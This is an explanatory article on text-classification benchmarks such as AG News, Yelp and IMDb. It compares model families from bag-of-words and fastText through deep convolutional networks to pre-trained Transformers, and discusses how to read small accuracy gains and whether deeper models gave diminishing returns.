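# Diminishing returns from complex models on text-classification benchmarks, and how to read small gains

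## What are the standard text-classification benchmarks, and how are models scored on them?

Text classification is the task of assigning a text one or more labels from a fixed set. The labels may be topics, such as sport or business for a news story, or sentiments, such as positive or negative for a review. Spam filters also classify text, using two labels.

Researchers compare classifiers on benchmarks, which are datasets with a fixed test set and a scoring rule. Between 2015 and 2019, deeper and more elaborate neural networks raised the scores on a small group of these datasets, usually by less each time, while much simpler models often came close. How much those gains matter depends first on what the datasets contain and how the scores are calculated.

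### Training sets, test sets and scores

A benchmark's training set contains texts with their correct labels. A learning algorithm uses both to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The model then assigns labels to the texts in the test set, which are not used in training. Accuracy is the share of these labels that match the benchmark's, and the error rate is one minus the accuracy. Many researchers also hold back part of the training set as a validation set, which they use to choose settings such as the learning rate (how far the parameters move at each step).

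Any score has to be compared with what guessing would achieve. A random guess is right half the time with two classes of equal size, and a tenth of the time with ten. When classes are uneven, always guessing the largest one does better than guessing at random. In TREC-6, a set of questions sorted by the kind of answer they need, 138 of the 500 test questions are labeled "description", so a program that always chose that label would score 27.6%.

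Relative error reduction is the drop in error rate divided by the earlier error rate. If the error rate falls from 5% to 4%, accuracy rises by one percentage point and a fifth of the errors are removed. A fall from 40% to 39% raises accuracy by the same amount but removes only a fortieth of the errors. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) compared models this way in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, dividing the difference between two models' error rates by the comparison model's error rate.

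Relative error reduction makes small changes look large when accuracy is already near 100%. On a test set of 70,000 texts, a fall in error from 1.4% to 1.3% is a 7% relative reduction but only 70 fewer errors. Percentage points don't reflect the size of the test set. One point is five questions on TREC-6 and 6,500 reviews on Amazon Review Full.

### The eight large datasets

In 2015, most open datasets for text classification were small, and convolutional networks usually need a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues wanted to try these networks on raw characters, so they built eight larger datasets, which later papers adopted as a standard set. Within each dataset, every class has the same number of examples.

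| Dataset | Task | Classes | Training texts | Test texts | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | News topic | 4 | 120,000 | 7,600 | Category of the article |
| Sogou News | News topic (Chinese) | 5 | 450,000 | 60,000 | Web address of the article |
| DBpedia | Type of thing an article describes | 14 | 560,000 | 70,000 | DBpedia's ontology |
| Yelp Review Polarity | Sentiment | 2 | 560,000 | 38,000 | Star rating |
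| Yelp Review Full | Sentiment | 5 | 650,000 | 50,000 | Star rating |
| Yahoo! Answers | Question topic | 10 | 1,400,000 | 60,000 | Category on the site |
| Amazon Review Full | Sentiment | 5 | 3,000,000 | 650,000 | Star rating |
| Amazon Review Polarity | Sentiment | 2 | 3,600,000 | 400,000 | Star rating |

Zhang and colleagues did not pay anyone to read and label these texts. They took labels from what the sources already recorded, which is how they could reach millions of examples. For AG News they started from 496,835 categorised articles and kept the four largest categories, which Rusert and Srinivasan (2025), in *AG News Dataset*, list as World, Sports, Business and Science/Tech. The text of each item is only the title and a short description. DBpedia is a volunteer project that extracts structured information from Wikipedia, and the benchmark uses 14 of its classes that do not overlap.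 For Yahoo! Answers the text consists of a question and its best answer. (The paper's description of that dataset gives 5,000 test questions per class, which would make 50,000, but its own table and later papers give 60,000.)

For Sogou, Zhang and colleagues (2015) sorted web domains into topics by hand, gave each story the topic of its domain, and converted the Chinese text into Pinyin, the romanised spelling, so that models for English could run on it unchanged. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, built a new version in Chinese characters, with six classes, 54,000 training texts and 6,000 test texts. Sogou scores from the two papers therefore come from different tests.

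The review datasets come in pairs. The "full" task is to predict the exact number of stars, and the "polarity" task is to predict only whether the review is positive or negative. For Yelp polarity, Zhang and colleagues counted one and two stars as negative, and three and four as positive. A review's text may not show whether the reviewer gave three stars or four. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Conneau, Schwenk and colleagues (2016) point to fine-grained sentiment as a task where clear labels are hard to assign, and error rates are far higher on the five-star sets than on the two-class ones.

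### The smaller datasets

Papers from the same period also report results on a group of smaller benchmarks, some of them much older.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Training texts | Test texts | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | 25,000 | 25,000 | Star rating |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of single sentences | 2 | 6,920 | 1,821 | Three paid readers |
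| TREC-6 | Type of question | 6 | 5,452 | 500 | Annotators |
| 20 Newsgroups | Discussion topic | 20 | 11,314 | 7,532 | Group the message appeared in |
| R8 | News topic | 8 | 5,485 | 2,189 | Indexing staff |
| R52 | News topic | 52 | 6,532 | 2,568 | Indexing staff |
| Ohsumed | Disease category of medical abstracts | 23 | 3,357 | 4,043 | Medical subject headings |
| MR | Sentiment of single sentences | 2 | 7,108 | 3,554 | Reviewer's verdict on the film |

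IMDb's labels also come from star ratings, but the labelled sets leave out the difficult middle of the scale. According to the readme file in Hugging Face's *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, a rating of 4 or less out of 10 counts as negative and 7 or more as positive. The compilers allowed at most 30 reviews per film and put different films in the training and test sets, so a model gains nothing by memorising the names of actors in a well-liked film.

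The two sentence-level sentiment sets, MR and SST-2, both come from the same 10,662 sentences from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, half positive and half negative. MR gives each sentence the verdict of the whole review. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, instead broke the sentences into 215,154 phrases and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to rate them. Three people rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. Many whole sentences seemed neutral when read alone. SST-2 leaves out these neutral sentences, about a fifth of the data, while MR keeps them and labels them positive or negative.

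*Learning Question Classifiers*, the source of TREC-6, had annotators sort factual questions into six answer types (abbreviation, entity, description, human, location, numeric value) and 50 finer classes. Annotators gave each question only the label they thought most suitable, although Li and Roth acknowledge that the boundaries between classes are unclear. Their example is "What do bats eat?", which could belong to the finer classes food, plant or animal.

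Papers on graph networks use MR and the remaining sets. Each message in 20 Newsgroups is labeled with the Usenet discussion group that carried it. About 4% of the articles appeared in more than one group, according to UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999). *BertGCN* (2021) describes the usual version, which splits training and test messages by posting date. R8 and R52 are subsets of Reuters-21578, a collection of 1987 newswire stories. Staff at Reuters and the company Carnegie Group chose its categories, according to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Reuters-21578 Text Categorization Collection* (1997).

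Ohsumed consists of abstracts from MEDLINE, the US database of medical literature, and its 23 classes come from the database's subject headings. To get a single-label test, Yao, Mao and Luo (2018), in *Graph Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, started with 13,929 abstracts and dropped the nearly half that had more than one disease category, which left 7,400. Ohsumed is the only one of these benchmarks with more test texts than training texts.

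### The families of models

The oldest approach still in regular use is the bag of words, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order. Zhang and colleagues kept the 50,000 most frequent words of each training set, so each text became a list of 50,000 counts, nearly all zero. A linear classifier multiplies each count by a learned weight for each class, adds up the products, and picks the class with the highest total. Researchers often refine the counts with TF-IDF, which multiplies each one by the logarithm of the ratio of the total number of texts to the number containing the word, so that common words like "the" count for little. They also add n-grams, which are runs of consecutive words, so that "not good" becomes a feature. Zhang and colleagues used n-grams of up to five words and kept the 500,000 most frequent.

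Averaged word vectors replace the long list of counts with a short list of numbers. The model learns a vector, also called an embedding, for each word, and a linear classifier takes the average of the vectors in a text as input. The best-known example is fastText, introduced by Joulin, Grave and colleagues in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016). On the eight large datasets, its vectors had only ten numbers each. Averaging discards word order, as counting does, so fastText also uses vectors for pairs of neighbouring words.

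A convolutional network does use the order of words or characters. It slides small filters along the text, and each filter produces a high value where a certain pattern of neighbouring words or characters occurs. Pooling layers then shorten the sequence by keeping only the largest value in each stretch, and the next layer of filters works on what is left. The network of Zhang and colleagues had six convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and read the first 1,014 characters of a text. Conneau and colleagues stacked many more convolutional layers, with filters only three positions wide, so four layers in a row cover nine characters.

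Recurrent networks process a text one word at a time and update a vector, called the state, at each step. In a plain recurrent network, information about early words tends to fade from the state. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds gates that control what the state keeps and drops. A classifier then takes the last state, or the average of all the states, as its input. Some versions process the text in both directions.

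Attention is a component that computes a weight for every word and uses the weights to form an average, so that "dreadful" can count for more than "film". It began as an addition to recurrent networks. The hierarchical attention network that Yang and colleagues published in 2016 applies it to the words within each sentence and to the sentences within each document.

Graph networks for text start from the whole collection. In the Text GCN of Yao and colleagues, every document and every distinct word is a node, giving 61,603 nodes for 20 Newsgroups. Links between a document and its words have TF-IDF weights, and two words are linked if they occur within the same 20-word window more often than chance would predict. Each layer of the network mixes a node's vector with those of its neighbours, so after two layers information can pass from one document to another through a word they share. The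 graph includes the test documents, without their labels, during training. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Galke, Diera and colleagues, 2022) calls this setup transductive and considers it a practical drawback, because classifying new documents would require rebuilding the graph and retraining. Bag-of-words models and networks that process words in sequence do not have this limitation.

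The last family, pre-trained Transformers, relies on attention throughout. In each block of a Transformer, every token (a word or piece of a word) receives a weighted mixture of information from all the others. BERT, which Google released in 2018, has 12 such blocks in its base version. In pre-training, it learns from large amounts of unlabelled text by filling in hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. To turn it into a classifier, Sun and colleagues added a single new layer on top and fine-tuned the whole network, meaning they continued its training on the labelled examples. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, which is enough for every AG News item but too few for 13% of IMDb reviews, so longer texts have to be cut or processed in parts. Later Transformers of the GPT type can also classify from written instructions and a few examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning.

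### What "complexity" measures

An architecture can be more complex because it has more layers, more kinds of component, or more parameters, or because it does more computation per text. A model can be more complex in one of these ways and not in others, though people often treat them as one scale.

Conneau and colleagues' network with 9 convolutional layers has 2.2 million parameters in those layers, and their network with 17 has 4.3 million, so parameters nearly double along with depth. Going from 17 to 29 layers adds only 0.3 million, for a total of 4.6 million, because all twelve extra layers have 64 or 128 channels. A layer with filters three positions wide and *n* channels in and out has about 3*n*² weights, which is about 12,000 for 64 channels and 786,000 for 512. Together, the twelve layers add about 370,000 weights. These totals exclude the fully connected layers at the top of the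 network, which by the sizes in the paper hold more than 12 million weights at any depth.

Computation grew much faster than the convolutional parameters, which increased by 7% between 17 and 29 layers. Joulin and colleagues list the time for one epoch, a single pass through the training set. Over the same range it rose from 37 to 51 minutes on AG News and from 4 hours 20 minutes to 7 hours on Amazon Review Full, an increase of roughly 40% to 60%. The narrow layers take little memory, but they come early in the network, before pooling has shortened the text, and each filter runs at every position.

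fastText diverges in the other direction. Its table for word pairs has 10 million slots, and at ten numbers per slot that is 100 million parameters, over twenty times as many as the convolutional layers of the 29-layer network. Yet one epoch on AG News takes a second on an ordinary processor, because each text involves only the few slots that match its own words. By parameter count fastText is the larger model, and by depth or running time it is by far the smaller.

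## How much accuracy did deeper networks and pre-training add?

Between 2015 and 2019, the error rates that leading papers reported on AG News fell from 9.51% to 4.45%. The first model was the character network of Zhang and colleagues. A year later, Conneau and colleagues built the much deeper 29-layer VDCNN (very deep convolutional neural network). DPCNN, from Johnson and Zhang's *Deep Pyramid Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* (2017), went back to words as input. The other three models were pre-trained on outside text: ULMFiT, from Howard and Ruder's *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018); BERT, which Sun and colleagues fine-tuned on these benchmarks; and XLNet, from Yang, Dai and colleagues' *XLNet* (2019).

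The table gives test error rates in percent. The first three papers have no IMDb results.

| Model | Year | AG News | DBpedia | Yelp polarity | Yelp Full | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character CNN | 2015 | 9.51 | 1.55 | 4.88 | 37.95 | – |
| VDCNN | 2016 | 8.67 | 1.29 | 4.28 | 35.28 | – |
| DPCNN | 2017 | 6.87 | 0.88 | 2.64 | 30.58 | – |
| ULMFiT | 2018 | 5.01 | 0.80 | 2.16 | 29.98 | 4.60 |
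| BERT-large | 2019 | 4.86 | 0.62 | 2.04 | 29.25 | 4.86 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 4.45 | 0.60 | 1.37 | 27.05 | 3.20 |

The rows are not equally strict. The top row gives the lowest test error on each dataset among eight versions of Zhang and colleagues' character network. The VDCNN row does the same with nine combinations of depth and pooling, so its AG News and Yelp Full figures come from different networks. The BERT row gives Sun and colleagues' results for the large version, which has 24 Transformer blocks. Yang and colleagues compare XLNet with other BERT-large results, taken from *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (2019). The IMDb error there is 4.51% instead of 4.86%, so two groups fine-tuning the same model can differ by 0.35 percentage points.

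### Adding layers to a character network

Zhang and colleagues used characters as input because a network that needs no word list can run on many languages and might learn to handle misspellings. On AG News and DBpedia, their network made more errors than a linear classifier on n-grams, whose error rates were 7.64% and 1.31%. Conneau and colleagues thought the network was too shallow, since image classifiers had improved a great deal with depth and some had more than 150 layers.

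VDCNN consists of repeated blocks of two convolutional layers. Batch normalisation after each layer rescales the outputs so that they stay in a similar range from layer to layer. Conneau and colleagues made the network deeper by adding blocks while keeping the input, data and training schedule the same, which makes this the cleanest test of depth in the series.

On Amazon Full, the versions with max-pooling had error rates of 37.95% with 9 layers, 37.39% with 17 and 37.00% with 29. The first eight extra layers reduced the error rate by 0.56 percentage points, and the next twelve reduced it by 0.39. Together, the twenty extra layers reduced the number of errors on the 650,000 test reviews by about 6,200, or 2.5%. That relative reduction is at the low end. For the same increase in depth, it was 3.7% on Yahoo! Answers, 4.8% on AG News and 12% on Yelp polarity.

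Adding depth reduced error fairly consistently, in 43 of 48 comparisons across the eight datasets, three kinds of pooling and two increases in depth. (Conneau and colleagues count two exceptions, but their table shows five.) The choice of pooling could matter more than depth. At 29 layers, replacing max-pooling with k-max pooling, which keeps the *k* largest values in the whole sequence instead of one from each short stretch, raised the error on Amazon Full by 1.39 points, which is more than the gain from tripling the depth.

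Conneau and colleagues then increased the depth to 49 layers on Yelp Full. They trained networks at each depth with and without shortcut connections, which add a block's input to its output.

| Test error (%) | 9 layers | 17 layers | 29 layers | 49 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without shortcuts | 37.63 | 36.10 | 35.28 | 37.41 |
| With shortcuts | 40.27 | 39.18 | 36.01 | 36.15 |

Without shortcuts, the 49-layer network did about as badly as the 9-layer one. Overfitting doesn't explain this, because a network that memorises its training set has a low training error and a high test error, and here the training error rose as well, from 29.57% at 29 layers to 35.54% at 49. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) had already found the same pattern, called degradation, in image networks. In principle, a deeper network can do at least as well as a shallower one on the training set,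 because its extra layers could pass their input along unchanged, but training doesn't find that solution. Training sends a correction signal, the gradient, back from the output through every layer, and in a very deep plain network this signal can be too weak to be useful by the time it reaches the early layers.

A shortcut gives the gradient a direct path around each block, and the block only has to learn what to change in its input. Shortcuts recovered most of the accuracy lost at 49 layers, reducing the error from 37.41% to 36.15%, but the 29-layer network without shortcuts was still better by 0.87 points. They also made every shallower network worse. Londt, Gao and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evolving Character-level Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* that the 49-layer test covers only this dataset, so it isn't clear that 29 layers is the best depth elsewhere.

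### Words instead of characters

A word-based network with a single convolutional layer achieved much of the largest early improvement in the table, the one between VDCNN and DPCNN. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* (Johnson and Zhang, 2016) tested this network on all eight large datasets, using words instead of characters as input. Each filter covers three or five neighbouring words, and the vocabulary is limited to the 30,000 most common words. The network's error was 6.95% on AG News, 1.12% on DBpedia, 3.44% on Yelp polarity and 34.21% on Yelp Full. Each of these is lower than VDCNN's figure with 29 layers, and VDCNN was clearly ahead only on Amazon Full (37.00% against 37.51%).

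Johnson and Zhang did not consider this a rigorous comparison. Conneau and colleagues cut or padded every text to 1,014 characters, and nobody knows how much accuracy they lost by doing so. The one-layer network also had 45 million parameters, about ten times as many as VDCNN's convolutional layers, because it stores weights for every word in its vocabulary. Still, the result makes sense, because a character-level network has to use some of its layers to work out which strings are words, while a word-level network receives words as input.

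In *Do Convolutional Networks need to be Deep for Text Classification?*, Le, Cerisara and Denis (2017) tested depth with both kinds of input in one set of experiments. Their shallow network had one layer with filters of three widths side by side. Their deep one was a DenseNet, a design from image recognition in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers.

Adding layers lowered the error of character-level networks but raised that of word-level networks. With characters, going from one layer to 32 lowered the error on AG News from 9.3% to 7.9% and on Yelp Full from 39.7% to 35.9%. With words, the one-layer network had an error of 7.8% on AG News and 35.1% on Yelp Full, the best 20-layer network had 8.3% and 35.5%, and the same design with 32 layers had 8.6% and 36.4%. The one-layer word network was therefore also slightly more accurate than the 32-layer character network.

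The comparison between word and character networks favours words, because Le and colleagues started the word networks from vectors pre-trained on 100 billion words of Google News, while the character networks had no pre-trained vectors. The comparison between shallow and deep word networks doesn't have this problem. Le and colleagues suspected that word sequences are too short for depth to matter (an AG News item averages 45 words and 219 characters), but they did not test this.

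Whether depth improves accuracy depends on the network's design. DPCNN, a 15-layer word-level network, is clearly more accurate than a one-layer network on the five largest datasets. Its first layer turns short stretches of words into vectors. The network then alternates between a block of two convolutional layers with a shortcut and a pooling layer that halves the length of the sequence. Because of the halving, each block does half the computation of the one before, so the total stays below twice that of the first block (1 + ½ + ¼ + … < 2), however many blocks there are. Each halving also doubles the stretch of text that a filter covers, so later layers can connect words that are far apart. VDCNN also shortens the sequence, but it doubles the number of channels each time, which cancels the reduction in computation.

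DPCNN also uses unsupervised embeddings, which the same researchers had already added to the one-layer network in 2016. Before the main training, they trained small networks to predict the neighbouring words from a stretch of five or nine words, and gave the outputs to the classifier as extra input. The small networks were trained only on the benchmark's own training texts, without their labels.

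Comparing the two papers shows roughly what each ingredient did on Yelp Full. The one-layer network had an error of 34.21%. Extra layers alone reduced it to 31.61%, and embeddings alone to 32.39%. If the gains simply added up, the two together would give 29.8%. The actual figure is 30.58%, so each was worth less when the other was already there. On Yelp polarity, depth alone brought the error down by only 0.14 points and the embeddings alone by 0.54. (The networks also differ in width and in how they represent a stretch of words, so this isn't a perfect ablation.)

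Johnson and Zhang found no substantial change in error beyond 15 layers. On the two smaller datasets in the table, depth did not help. The one-layer network with embeddings had an error of 6.57% on AG News and 0.84% on DBpedia, against 6.87% and 0.88% for DPCNN. Johnson and Zhang attributed this to the amount of training data, since more complex models need more. The drop in error on AG News from VDCNN to DPCNN therefore has little to do with depth, because DPCNN has about half as many layers as VDCNN and the one-layer network did better than either.

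### Pre-training on outside text

ULMFiT has a simpler architecture than DPCNN, an ordinary three-layer LSTM with no attention or shortcuts. Howard and Ruder changed the training, which has three stages. First, the network learns to predict the next word on 103 million words of Wikipedia. Then it continues the same task on the benchmark's own texts, so that it adapts to film reviews or news. Finally, it trains on the labels, starting with the top layer and adding the lower layers one at a time, because large early updates can wipe out what the network learned from Wikipedia. Howard and Ruder trained one model to read the text forwards and another to read it backwards, then averaged their predictions. Averaging lowered the IMDb error from 5.30% to 4.58%.

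Compared with the best earlier result, the relative error reduction was 24% on AG News, 18% on Yelp polarity, 5% on DBpedia and 2% on Yelp Full. Howard and Ruder also took the method apart. These are error rates in percent on held-out training data, for the forward model only:

| Training | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier from scratch | 9.93 | 13.36 | 6.81 |
| All stages except Wikipedia | 5.63 | 10.67 | 5.52 |
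| All stages | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |

On AG News, which has 120,000 labelled articles, ULMFiT's pre-training on Wikipedia added 0.14 points of accuracy. Nearly all of the gain over training from scratch came from the other stages, which use only the benchmark's own texts. On TREC-6, which has about 5,500 questions, pre-training on Wikipedia nearly halved the error. Outside text matters most when labels are scarce. With 100 labelled examples, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on 1,000 examples for IMDb and 2,000 for AG News.

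BERT brought a different architecture and much more text, about 13 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia, but its base version did slightly worse than ULMFiT on four of the five datasets in the table and better only on DBpedia. Sun and colleagues improved on it in two ways. Using the large version, which has twice as many blocks and wider layers, lowered the IMDb error from 5.40% to 4.86% and the AG News error from 5.25% to 4.86%. Continuing the base version's pre-training for 100,000 steps on the benchmark's own training texts, without labels, gave 4.37% on IMDb and 4.80% on AG News. The base version with extra pre-training also did better than the large version on Yelp polarity, but worse on Yelp Full and DBpedia.

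This extra step is much the same as the second stage of ULMFiT, and with it BERT-base beats ULMFiT on all five datasets. So the missing training stage explains plain BERT-base's loss to a three-layer LSTM better than the difference between LSTMs and Transformers does.

Sun and colleagues also measured what each block contributes by attaching the classifier to the output of each of BERT-base's 12 blocks in turn, fine-tuning the model and recording the error on IMDb. The error was 11.07% at layer 0 (the first block), 7.83% at layer 4, and 6.83% at both layers 5 and 6. It then fell by a few tenths of a point per layer to 5.46% at layer 10. Layer 11 lowered it to 5.42%, a difference of ten reviews out of 25,000. Combining the outputs of all 12 layers did not help (5.44%).

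The curve illustrates diminishing returns well, but it does not show how well a six-block model would do. Google pre-trained all 12 blocks together to fill in missing words, and that training does not push the middle layers to produce a finished summary of the text. A model pre-trained with only six blocks might well do better than 6.83%.

XLNet has the same number of blocks as BERT-large and a similar size, but Yang and colleagues changed the pre-training task. BERT predicts each hidden word separately, so if both "New" and "York" are hidden in "New York is a city", it can't use "New" to predict "York". XLNet predicts words one after another in a random order, so a prediction can use words on both sides, including those it has already predicted. It can also carry over information from earlier in a long text.

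XLNet also trained on far more text than BERT. It used 32.9 billion word pieces, of which the books and Wikipedia text that BERT used make up 3.9 billion. The error rates in the table therefore reflect both a new method and more than eight times the data. Yang and colleagues compared the two models trained on the same text, but not on these datasets. The only sentiment benchmark in that comparison was SST-2, where XLNet's accuracy was 94.4% and BERT's was 94.0%. XLNet's gains in the table are much larger, so the additional text probably accounts for much of the difference.

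Other evidence separates pre-training from architecture. *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?* (2021) found that three kinds of convolutional network gained as much from pre-training as Transformers did. It argues that researchers had conflated the success of Transformers with that of pre-training, because nearly all large-scale pre-training had used Transformers. Unlabelled text can also make up for a lack of labels. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* describes training a model to give the same answer for a text and a reworded copy, made for example by translating the text into another language and back. With 20 labelled IMDb reviews and a large set of unlabelled ones, the error was 4.20%, lower than either figure for BERT-large with all 25,000 labels.

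### Did the gains shrink?

The answer depends on the unit. This table splits the four years at DPCNN, the last model in the series without outside text.

| Dataset | Character CNN to DPCNN (2015–2017) | DPCNN to XLNet (2017–2019) |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 2.64 points, 28% of errors | 2.42 points, 35% of errors |
| DBpedia | 0.67 points, 43% of errors | 0.28 points, 32% of errors |
| Yelp polarity | 2.24 points, 46% of errors | 1.27 points, 48% of errors |
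| Yelp Full | 7.37 points, 19% of errors | 3.53 points, 12% of errors |

In percentage points, the gains were smaller in the second period on all four datasets. In relative terms, they grew on AG News and Yelp polarity and shrank on the other two. XLNet's result on IMDb shows how different the same gain can look in the two measures. Compared with the BERT-large figure that Yang and colleagues used, the error fell from 4.51% to 3.20%, which is only 1.31 points but a relative reduction of 29%. That means about 800 wrong reviews instead of about 1,130, a difference that someone correcting the mistakes by hand would notice. On DBpedia, XLNet's gain over BERT-large was 0.02 points, or 14 articles out of 70,000, and was also small in relative terms.

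The gains did not shrink steadily from one model to the next. On Yelp polarity, BERT-large made 6% fewer errors than ULMFiT, and XLNet made 33% fewer than BERT-large.

Comparing successive models is also a loose test of diminishing returns, because each one changed several things at once and the later ones had a resource that the earlier ones lacked. Strictly, diminishing returns means that adding more of the same thing helps less and less. The two experiments that come closest to adding only layers both show this, in both units. On Amazon Full, the first increase in VDCNN's depth removed 1.5% of the errors and the second removed 1.0%. In BERT-base, moving the classifier from layer 0 to layer 5 removed 38% of the IMDb errors, and moving it from layer 5 to layer 11 removed 21%. The larger gains came from changes other than depth, such as using words instead of characters or training on unlabelled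 text.

Yelp Full had the smallest relative gains of the datasets in both periods, and the best model of 2019 still predicted the wrong number of stars for more than a quarter of the reviews.

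## How close do simple models come to complex ones?

On topic benchmarks, simple models often score within a point or two of complex networks that also train only on the benchmark's own data, and sometimes score higher. They tend to be further behind on sentiment benchmarks. Fine-tuned Transformers are nearly always more accurate than simple models on English text. The gap also depends on which simple model researchers choose.

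### Averaging word vectors

For the phrase "not good at all", fastText looks up seven vectors, four for the words and three for the pairs "not good", "good at" and "at all". It averages them into a list of ten numbers. A linear classifier then uses that list to score each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Training adjusts the vectors and the class weights together, to make this quantity as small as possible:

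−(1/N) Σ yₙ log f(BAxₙ)

Here A is the table of vectors for words and word pairs, and xₙ lists the words and pairs in text *n*, scaled so that multiplying by A averages their vectors. B holds the class weights, f is softmax, yₙ marks the correct label, and N is the number of texts. The quantity is large when the model gives the correct labels low probabilities. An ordinary linear classifier on word counts learns a separate weight for each word in each class. In fastText, the classes share the same ten numbers for each word, which Joulin and colleagues expected to help when some classes have few examples.

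"Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification" reports results for fastText trained for five epochs on each of eight large datasets, with only the learning rate chosen separately for each dataset, from four values. The table compares fastText's accuracy with that of VDCNN, a deep character-level network, and gives the time per epoch for the 29-layer VDCNN and for fastText with word pairs.

| Dataset | VDCNN (%) | fastText, words only (%) | fastText, words and pairs (%) | VDCNN epoch | fastText epoch |
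|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.5 | 51 min | 1 s |
| Sogou News | 96.8 | 93.9 | 96.8 | 56 min | 7 s |
| DBpedia | 98.7 | 98.1 | 98.6 | 1 h | 2 s |
| Yahoo! Answers | 73.4 | 72.0 | 72.3 | 2 h | 5 s |
| Yelp polarity | 95.7 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 1 h 9 min | 3 s |
| Yelp Full | 64.7 | 60.4 | 63.9 | 1 h 12 min | 4 s |
| Amazon polarity | 95.7 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 7 h | 10 s |
| Amazon Full | 63.0 | 55.8 | 60.2 | 7 h | 9 s |

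Using word pairs as features, fastText labelled about 90 more of the 7,600 AG News test articles correctly than VDCNN did. It tied with VDCNN on two datasets and was less accurate on the other five, by margins from 0.1 points on DBpedia to 2.8 points (about 18,000 test reviews) on Amazon Full. On Amazon Full, VDCNN took 2,800 times as long to train per epoch, running on a graphics processor (GPU) while fastText ran on 20 CPU threads. Joulin and colleagues note that newer software could run the character network of Zhang and colleagues about ten times faster. With the same speedup, VDCNN would still take nearly 300 times as long as fastText.

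Word pairs added at most one point on AG News, DBpedia and Yahoo! Answers, but between 1.9 and 4.4 points on the four review datasets. This makes sense, because a pair such as "not good" helps to classify a review, and few pairs help as much in classifying a topic. Sogou gained 2.9 points even though it is a topic dataset, probably because its Chinese text is in Pinyin, where many different words have the same spelling and a neighbouring word helps to tell them apart.

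fastText also shows how much the choice of simple model matters. On AG News it was only 0.1 points better than the best count-based classifier of Zhang and colleagues. On Yelp Full it was 5.9 points better, even though both are linear models on words or short runs of words. If a paper on a new network had used only word counts as its baseline there, most of its apparent gain could have come from the weakness of that baseline.

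Stronger models soon overtook VDCNN. By 2019, XLNet made 41% fewer errors than fastText on AG News and 68% fewer on Yelp polarity.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Baseline Needs More Love*, tested several ways of combining word vectors. Their models start from GloVe vectors, which have 300 numbers per word and which other researchers had trained on a large amount of outside text. One variant averages the vectors, as fastText does. Another takes the largest value in each of the 300 positions, so a few strong words can decide the outcome. A third uses both results side by side. After training with the largest-value method, single positions often corresponded to a topic. The words with the highest values in one position included "coulomb" and "antimatter", and in another "midfield" and "juventus".

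The side-by-side variant had an accuracy of 92.66% on AG News and 73.53% on Yahoo! Answers, compared with 91.27% and 73.43% for the 29-layer VDCNN. It did worse than VDCNN by 2.0 points on Yelp polarity and 3.2 on Yelp Full, the five-star version. Shen and colleagues then added a fourth variant, which averages the vectors within each short window of neighbouring words and takes the largest value across all windows. This raised accuracy from 93.76% to 95.81% on Yelp polarity, slightly above VDCNN, and from 61.11% to 63.79% on Yelp Full.

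They attribute the weakness on sentiment to word order, noting that "not really good" and "really not good" differ in strength. But averaging over a three-word window gives the same result for both phrases. The fourth variant mostly captures which words are close together, and that was enough to recover most of the lost accuracy.

Combining vectors this way takes no trained parameters. A convolutional layer with *d* filters, each covering *n* words, has *nKd* weights, where *K* is the length of a word vector, and an LSTM with a state of length *d* has about 4*d*(*K* + *d*). With *K* and *d* both 300 and windows of five words, the convolutional layer has 450,000 weights and the LSTM about 720,000. On Yahoo! Answers, the side-by-side model had 61,000 parameters apart from the word vectors, compared with 541,000 for a convolutional network and 1.8 million for an LSTM. It trained in 63 seconds,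 compared with 171 for the convolutional network and 598 for the LSTM. These models had a simpler architecture than VDCNN, but they also used GloVe vectors, a form of pre-training that VDCNN did not have.

### Recurrent networks without attention

A model that reads words in order can also be simple if it leaves out other components. *Rethinking Complex Neural Network Architectures for Document Classification* (Adhikari, Ram and colleagues, 2019) tested a single-layer LSTM that reads the text in both directions (a BiLSTM), keeps the largest value of each number in its state across the text, and passes these values to a classifier. The paper compared this model with the hierarchical attention network, which applies attention to words and then to sentences, and with SGM, which generates a document's labels one after another.

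They also trained a version of the BiLSTM with regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training data. They mainly removed some words and set some LSTM weights to zero at random during training, and used a running average of the parameters instead of their final values.

Two of the datasets, Reuters and AAPD (abstracts of scientific papers), allow several labels per document. The score for these is F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model found. The IMDB dataset here has 135,669 reviews and ten classes, one for each star rating, and is separate from the two-class IMDB benchmark.

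| Model | Reuters (F1) | AAPD (F1) | IMDB, ten classes (accuracy) | Yelp 2014 (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM on TF-IDF | 86.1 | 69.1 | 42.4 | 59.6 |
| Hierarchical attention, re-implemented | 85.2 | 68.0 | 51.2 | 67.9 |
| Hierarchical attention, original paper | – | – | 49.4 | 70.5 |
| SGM | 78.8 | 71.0 | – | – |
| Plain BiLSTM | 84.9 | 69.6 | 52.1 | 68.4 |
| Regularised BiLSTM | 87.0 | 70.5 | 52.8 | 68.7 |

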